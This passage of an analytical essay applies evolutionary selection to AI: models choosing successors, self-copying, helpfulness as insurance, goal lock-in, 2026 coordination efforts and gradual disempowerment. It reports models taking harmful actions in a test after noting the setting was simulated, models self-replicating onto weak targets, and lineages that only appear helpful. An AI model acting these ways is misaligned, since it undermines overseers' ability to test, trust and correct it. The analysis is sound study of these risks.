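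Tests by Anthropic provide some evidence on whether such behaviour carries over from one model to the next. After Claude Mythos 5 took harmful actions in an incident of its own, Anthropic put two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, through a simulation of the same situation. Both took harmful actions substantially less often than Mythos 5, but still at rates that Anthropic found concerning. This is consistent with developers selecting and training against a trait with partial success. However, the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their environment was simulated. They might behave better in a real environment, or they might mistake a real one for a simulation.

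### When the breeder is an AI

People made the decisions about GPT-4o and GPT-6.1 Astra. AI systems are now doing more of the research that produces new models, so they could eventually make some of these decisions too. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models* (2026) reports that Anthropic said in September that Claude, under human supervision, led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February.

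Anthropic acknowledges that it used its own models to rate the work. If they gave Claude too much credit, the figure would be too high, but that probably wouldn't explain the whole increase. If they had wrongly credited Claude with one task in ten all along, the February figure would have been around 10% even if Claude had led nothing. So if Anthropic used the same rater and criteria in both months, most of the rise should be real. The significance of the 26% also depends on which tasks it includes, because one decision about which model to release matters more to the future of AI than a hundred small experiments.

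The ratings may still be an improvement on the earlier evidence. METR reviewed the risk report that Anthropic published in February 2026 and found that the company had based its judgement about automated research mainly on an internal survey of 16 staff. By then, Anthropic's models had reached the top of most of its autonomy tests. If two of the 16 changed their minds, the survey result would move by more than 12 percentage points.

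Other measures suggest that Claude does much of the work of producing variants. eWeek's *Anthropic Warning* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its codebase in May 2026, and that the company's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. But Anthropic said that people still drove the development of its models. By Boudry and Friederich's criterion, Claude would still be domesticated even if it wrote all of the code, as long as people chose what to keep. People would lose control of its reproduction if Claude picked its own successor, however little code it wrote.

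What the human supervisors do therefore matters. In one experiment, Anthropic had AI agents work as safety researchers, studying how to train a stronger model with help from a weaker one. People chose two small models, partly because they were quick to train, and tuned four existing methods by hand for comparison. An agent in this position can invent a method that is better by a standard people have set.

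Supervision can also become a formality. Someone with 100 AI-led experiments to review in an eight-hour day has less than five minutes for each, and may approve whatever the AI's own summary recommends. The AI then does most of the selecting, even though a person approves every result.

An AI that chose its successors would, unlike a human breeder, belong to the lineage it was selecting. The same is true of peahens choosing mates. If they prefer long tails, their sons tend to inherit long tails and their daughters tend to inherit the preference, so both can become more extreme together. A model that favors flattery might likewise choose a more flattering successor, which would then favor flattery more strongly when choosing its own successor. The selection criterion would therefore change over generations, unlike the fixed criterion of Lo and Zhao's faulty evaluator.

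Suppose each model prefers a successor that is 0.1 units more flattering than itself. If nobody intervenes, flattery rises by 0.1 every generation without limit. If people remove a fraction *c* of the flattery from each new model, the next level is

f′ = (1 − c)(f + 0.1)

which settles at 0.1(1 − *c*)/*c*. With *c* at one half, flattery levels off at 0.1. With *c* at one tenth, it levels off at 0.9, or nine times as high. So supervisors don't have to correct every fault, but the result gets much worse as they correct less. Nobody has shown that current models choose in this way, and developers could make it less likely by using judges from a different lineage.

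### The conditions for feral evolution

As of mid-October 2026, AI development meets some of the conditions for feral evolution but not others.

| Condition | Status | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI systems vary | Met | People constantly modify models, prompts and agents' notes |
| Copies inherit the differences | Met when people do the copying, partly met when AI does | Families of models on Hugging Face resemble one another; inherited notes helped a small model in Zhou and Freeman's tests |
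| The differences affect how many copies there are | Met, mostly through people's choices | Users prolonged GPT-4o's availability; OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra |
| AI systems can copy themselves without help | Partly met | Models have done so on deliberately weak targets, after researchers told them to |
| Copies can get resources and survive attempts to remove them | Unmet in public tests | Nobody has shown AI spreading among real consumer devices |
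| People don't control which variants spread | Unmet for leading models, partly met for reposted personas | Developers can withdraw their models but not prompts that users repost |

The ability to copy is the condition most likely to change soon, and this would matter most for open-weight models, because no developer can recall them. But even a model that spread by itself through thousands of television boxes would not evolve if every copy were exact. Selection could make it more aggressive or better at hiding only if the copies varied and people left enough of them running for the more successful versions to take over.

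## Whether planning can end selection in the long run

People can withdraw a model or delete unauthorised copies, but to keep control of AI's evolution they would have to continue doing this for centuries, whoever was in power. In "The Future of Human Evolution" (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered what might happen if nobody controlled evolution, and concluded that lasting control might require a single authority over the whole world.

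### Bostrom's argument for a single authority

Bostrom describes two ways in which competition could remove what people value while intelligence keeps increasing. In one, minds run as software and hand over more and more of their thinking to specialised modules, because the modules do it better. This might end with a busy, highly intelligent economy that contains no conscious beings. In the other, minds stay conscious, but those that spend time on music, jokes and friendship lose out to those that only work and copy themselves.

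Bostrom answers the objection that music and jokes must be useful because they evolved. He says they may have evolved as displays that are hard to fake, since it takes a healthy brain to be witty. Software minds could prove their abilities in other ways, for example by letting an auditor inspect them, and would then gain nothing from being funny.

A group can lose a competition without dying out. Suppose minds that enjoy themselves increase by 1% a year and minds that only work increase by 2%, starting from equal numbers. After 1,000 years, there are about 21,000 times as many minds that enjoy themselves as at the start, but they make up only one mind in 19,000. They are in danger once resources run short, because they have to compete with the rest for energy and computers.

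One country couldn't solve this by protecting leisure, because countries that didn't would outgrow it. Bostrom therefore thinks that if evolution is leading to a terrible outcome, only a singleton, a world order with one decision-maker at the top, could change its course. A singleton might be a democratic world government, a dictatorship or an AI. In *What is a singleton?*, Bostrom (2006) says that singletons could be good, bad or neutral, and that a good one could solve coordination problems that may be unsolvable while many independent powers exist.

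Such a singleton could let selection continue. Bostrom proposes that it change what makes minds successful, for example by taxing those that only copy themselves and subsidising those that live well. The singleton would then influence which traits spread worldwide, as a breeder does with a herd.

Bostrom's argument depends on whether the things people value are a handicap in competition. If conscious minds turn out to be the best workers, competition will preserve consciousness without help. Nobody knows whether they will, so Bostrom has shown that competition could have a terrible result, but not that it probably will.

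### Too little selection

The economist Robin Hanson has nearly the opposite worry. In "Beware Cultural Drift" (Quillette, 2024), he argues that cultures stay healthy only if there are many of them, the badly adapted ones fail, and their norms don't change faster than selection can weed out mistakes. For most of history, thousands of small societies met these conditions, often through famine and conquest. Today's societies are richer, more peaceful and more alike, and they change their values quickly. Hanson concludes that their norms now drift, and that much of the drift will be harmful.

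In the Price equation, a single world culture has no rivals to differ from, so the covariance term is zero and only transmission can change the culture. Hanson contrasts this with companies, which still go bankrupt in large numbers, so selection continues to act on how they operate.

His main example is falling birth rates. If norms that discourage having children persist, he expects small, insular groups with large families to replace today's majority. About 400,000 Amish live in North America, and their numbers have been doubling roughly every 20 years. At that rate they would outnumber today's world population in under 300 years.

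The growth of the Amish also weakens Hanson's claim that selection has nearly stopped, because that growth is selection, though it is slow and acts on groups that the main culture hasn't absorbed. Low birth rates also don't show that a norm is harmful, unless the standard is leaving descendants. Bostrom would reject that standard, as would many people who have two children because they want two.

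Still, Hanson raises a serious problem for Bostrom's remedy. A singleton would be the most uniform culture possible, with no competitors to expose its mistakes. Bostrom's singleton could run experiments and let regions differ, but it would judge the results itself.

### Institutions that no longer need people

"Gradual Disempowerment" (Jan Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control without an AI seizing power or a singleton taking over. It argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people to function. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and customs survive only if people pass them on. If AI takes over these roles, the institutions could keep running while serving people's wishes less and less.

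Competition can make each replacement seem reasonable, as in Hendrycks's scenario of companies handing control to their AI agents. The effects also spread from one institution to another, because companies can use their profits from AI to influence laws and public opinion.

Children and pensioners seem to be a counterexample, because governments look after them even though they do little paid work. But they have relatives and voters on their side, and votes matter only if officials obey the result. The attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991 failed partly because commanders refused to storm the Russian parliament. A government with automated forces would not face that kind of refusal.

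Kulveit and colleagues' argument is therefore strongest for institutions in which people's refusal to cooperate currently has consequences. It doesn't show that people would lose everything at once or agree to every step. They could also keep some power by owning the companies that use AI, as long as courts enforced their ownership.

### Help as insurance

Samuel Butler suggested in 1863 that machines would treat people kindly because they depended on them. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, ask when this would be true if natural selection were shaping the machines. In their model, each AI copy either uses all its resources to replicate or spends a fraction *c* on helping people. Helping might make humanity richer and better able to support AI, but every AI lineage would share that benefit, including those that never helped. Dependence on people therefore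 isn't enough to make helpfulness spread.

The risk of breakdowns can make helping people spread among AIs. Copies in one lineage share weights and infrastructure, so a single fault can disable them all. Suppose this happens with probability *p* in each AI generation, and people then restore copies that helped them with probability *s* and copies that didn't with probability 1 − *s*. A lineage does best if some of its copies help, for much the same reason that plants benefit from making two kinds of seed when the weather is unpredictable.

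If people give no other rewards, the share of copies that help settles at

p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s + h)/(2s − 1)

or at zero if this is negative, and at 1 if it is above 1. Here *h* is the lineage's ability to restore itself, as a fraction of the restoration people can provide. With a 2% chance of a breakdown and a 10% cost of helping, the formula gives these results:

| How often people judge correctly, *s* | Ability to self-restore, *h* | Share of copies that help |
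| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 0 | 20% |
| 95% | 0 | 15% |
| 85% | 0 | 0 |
| 100% | 0.1 | 10% |
| 95% | 0.1 | 4% |
| 100% | 0.21 | 0 |

Even if people judge perfectly and the AI depends on them completely, only a fifth of the copies help. Helpfulness disappears if people judge correctly 85% of the time, or if the AI lineage can restore itself about a fifth as well as people can. People could get better results by also rewarding helpful copies when nothing has broken down. If the extra reward makes up for what a copy loses by helping, selection favours lineages in which every copy helps.

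This makes Kulveit and colleagues' argument more specific. People's cooperation gives them influence if they can withhold it from the particular systems that don't serve them. A customer who has to buy from some AI company, but can't tell which are harmful, has little influence over any of them.

Lo and Zhao also show how the arrangement could break down. A lineage would stop helping if investing in its own repairs became a form of insurance that took fewer resources. Growth can have the same effect, because if ten times as many copies share the same human repair crews, each gets a tenth of the help and *h* rises tenfold. People might also stop checking which AI is helpful, because checking takes effort but everyone benefits from the result, so those who leave the work to others do better.

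AI may help people, but not enough for them to survive. In the model, unhelpful AI harms people, and the harm increases as AI becomes more common. Lo and Zhao ran 1,000 simulations from one starting point, varying only the timing of the breakdowns. In 52% of them, helpfulness reached the level people needed within ten human generations. In the rest it didn't, usually because AI spread before people had become numerous enough to be worth helping. An AI population that can't restore itself at all never drives people to extinction in this model, because it collapses as they decline.

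Human control doesn't remove the problem either. In one example, people reduce the copying of any AI they judge unhelpful, but a tenth of their judgements are wrong. Cutting its copies by about 12% to 56% favours lineages that really help. A smaller cut favours selfish lineages, while a larger one favours lineages that only look helpful, because they avoid the penalties that honest lineages sometimes suffer by mistake. If control ends and people no longer favour helpful AI, a lineage that uses 5% of its resources to help shrinks by about 92% relative to a purely selfish one in 50 AI generations, or 25 years at two generations a year.

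All these results depend on quantities that nobody has measured, and Lo and Zhao describe their thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts. They treat AI's effect on the size of the human population as given instead of deriving it from a model of the economy, and mostly assume that AI adjusts at once to whatever selection favours. They also leave out AI systems that understand the selection process and plan around it. The model's most useful result, about shared benefits, doesn't depend on the particular values of these quantities.

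### Copying goals without error

A planner who didn't want to keep adjusting incentives could instead try to stop evolution by removing any one of Lewontin's conditions. The planner could copy every AI system the same number of times, however well it performed, so that no variant spread at another's expense. Engineers could build each new system from the same fixed design and discard whatever the old one had learned, so that nothing new was inherited. Or they could copy the systems so exactly that there were no variants.

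Computers have their greatest advantage over living things in exact copying. Cells copy DNA very accurately, yet a human child typically has dozens of mutations that neither parent had. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and lock-in*, argue that artificial general intelligence (AI that can do roughly any mental work people can) would make it possible to preserve detailed goals perfectly. Institutions run by such AI could then pursue those goals for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions.

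Suppose there are three copies of a file, and each bit (a single 0 or 1) in each copy has an independent one-in-a-million chance of flipping in a year. Once a year, a program compares the copies and restores each bit to the value that the majority have. With *p* now standing for the chance that a bit flips, this fails only if at least two copies of the same bit flip, which has a probability of

3p²(1 − p) + p³

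or about three in a trillion. For goals that fill one megabyte, or eight million bits, the results are:

| Copies | Chance that a bit is wrong after correction | Average wait for a wrong bit in the file |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 in a million | About 6 weeks |
| 3 | 3 in a trillion | About 42,000 years |
| 5 | 1 in 100,000 trillion | About 12.5 billion years |

Whether the errors are independent matters more than the number of copies. If the repair program has a one-in-a-million chance each year of corrupting every copy at once, the average time until all are corrupted can't exceed a million years, even with a thousand copies. Storing copies in different places protects against fires and earthquakes, but not against a fault in software they all use. Finnveden and colleagues accept that a worldwide catastrophe or deliberate action could still interrupt a very stable institution.

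The meaning of a text can also change while its words stay the same. The Fourteenth Amendment to the US Constitution has guaranteed "the equal protection of the laws" since 1868. In 1896 the Supreme Court decided that racial segregation was compatible with that guarantee, and in 1954 it decided that segregated schools were not, though the wording hadn't changed.

In the discussion of *The control problem unsolved or unsolvable*, a participant made a related objection to someone who thought an AI could use error-correcting codes to keep its successors aligned until the end of the universe. They called this "attributing a magical quality to error correction code", since a code that protects stored bits doesn't automatically protect what a system does with them. This is a good objection to relying on error correction alone. Today's neural networks don't store their goals separately from what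 they know, so further training can change both together. The objection would be weaker for a system that kept its goals in a separate file and learned everything else without changing them.

Finnveden and colleagues' proposal can partly answer the objection if the institution stores a whole mind along with the document. When a new question came up, the institution could start a fresh copy of the original AI and ask what it had meant. But the copy would first have to learn what had happened since, and whoever briefed it could influence its answer. The institution might reduce this risk by briefing several copies separately and looking for disagreements.

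Exact copying also doesn't stop rivals from growing faster. Suppose an AI-run world order controls 99% of all resources and increases them by 2% a year, while outsiders start with 1% and grow by 3%. The outsiders catch up in about 470 years, even if the order has preserved its goals perfectly. The order would therefore have to prevent outsiders from growing faster, which is why lock-in over very long periods needs something close to Bostrom's singleton. Such lock-in would preserve bad goals as well as good ones.

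### Coordination in 2026

Nobody has seriously tried to build a singleton, but the events of autumn 2026 show how hard even limited coordination is. In February 2026, Semafor's "Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development" had already reported that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors.

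On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the companies coordinate how fast they advance, and that governments cooperate globally. ANI's "Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development" (September 2026) reported that Anthropic immediately committed to the outside evaluators and that Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised to match this. Musk, who runs a rival AI company, wrote that Amodei was right. Three days later, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

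The companies' promises fit the theory that competition limits what each of them will do alone. A company can admit evaluators on its own and loses little by doing so. But a company that slows down loses customers unless its rivals slow down too, and Amodei got endorsements but no binding agreement on the slowdown part of the proposal.

Governments have not supplied one either. On 29 September President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. According to NDTV Profit (September 2026), the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding". He also vowed never to "stifle" AI. The next day, Google announced its new leading model, Gemini 4 Argon. The accord plainly hadn't stopped the AI race, though the announcement isn't evidence that Google had ignored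 the accord, since the company restricted access to the model at first.

The United States and China agreed in late September to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold regular talks, with the next exchange due by November. Axios's "U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions" (September 2026) covers the American announcement. China's statement called the talks simply the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". On 4 October, Trump named Jay Clayton to head a new "Super Intelligence Force". None of these steps gives anyone the power to stop a company or country from building a more capable system.

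It would be unfair to expect much more within a month. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963 but did not sign the treaty that let each inspect the other's missile bases until 1987. There may not be 24 years to do the same for AI, but the example shows that a weak agreement can come before a strong one. Companies have also held back without any agreement, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra. That protects people from one model, but selection continues among the remaining companies and models.

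Even if everyone adopted Amodei's proposal, it would only slow the competition and give people more time to choose what they want from AI. Bostrom's remedy requires an authority that can enforce such choices indefinitely. The 2026 agreements are evidence that rivals can agree to talks and inspections, but so far there is almost no evidence in them that rivals will give up the ability to compete.

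### Humans and AI as one unit

Selection could come to act on people and AI as a unit, rather than continuing among AI systems or being stopped by a planner. The biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg raised this possibility in "Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?" (2025). Selection has shifted in this way before. Plant and animal cells descend from a union between two kinds of microbe that once reproduced separately, and natural selection now acts on the combined cell.

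Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, writes that this would require pairs of humans and AI systems to vary and to produce new pairs that resemble them. Heavy use of AI isn't enough. A chatbot that a company keeps retraining might affect which people prosper, or even how many children they have, but a person and the chatbot don't reproduce as a pair.

Selection could act on humans and AI systems together if the AI systems reproduced on their own and became as dependent on human partners as some microbes are on their hosts. People could also create the necessary inheritance by rule. In Rainey's example, society ensures that each child receives an AI system derived from those its parents used. Families with different AI systems must pass on the differences, and these must affect how many descendants the families have, but the AI doesn't have to be part of the child's body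 or genes.

Families rarely pass down AI today. Parents hand down phones and accounts, but most children use the same commercial models as everyone else, and companies keep replacing those models. Suppose a child inherits an assistant shaped by the parents, and each year updates replace 10% of what remains of their influence. After 25 years, about 7% is left to pass on. Unless a family's AI were protected from company updates, selection would have very little to act on. Selection among family lineages would also be slow, since Lo and Zhao estimate that AI goes through 25 to 120 generations in one human generation.

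Companies might become subject to Darwinian selection sooner. Rainey points out that they vary and compete but don't ordinarily reproduce. If a company's routines, training methods and ways of making decisions were in a portable AI system, someone could copy the system, recruit new staff to work with it and produce a second company much like the first. Markets would then favour whichever combinations of people and AI produced the most descendants. Rainey expects such companies to select, train and keep people according to how well they follow the AI's routines.

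This is speculative, but it shows that a partnership wouldn't necessarily protect people's interests. Selection continues after two lineages join, though joining changes which differences it acts on. The partners can become more cooperative because neither can reproduce without the other, but the cooperation can still be very unequal. One of the two microbes that formed the ancestor of our cells gave rise to the nucleus, which regulates the cell. The other became the mitochondrion, which supplies energy and has lost most of its genes. Rainey warns that people could end up in the mitochondrion's position, and that having created AI would not protect them.
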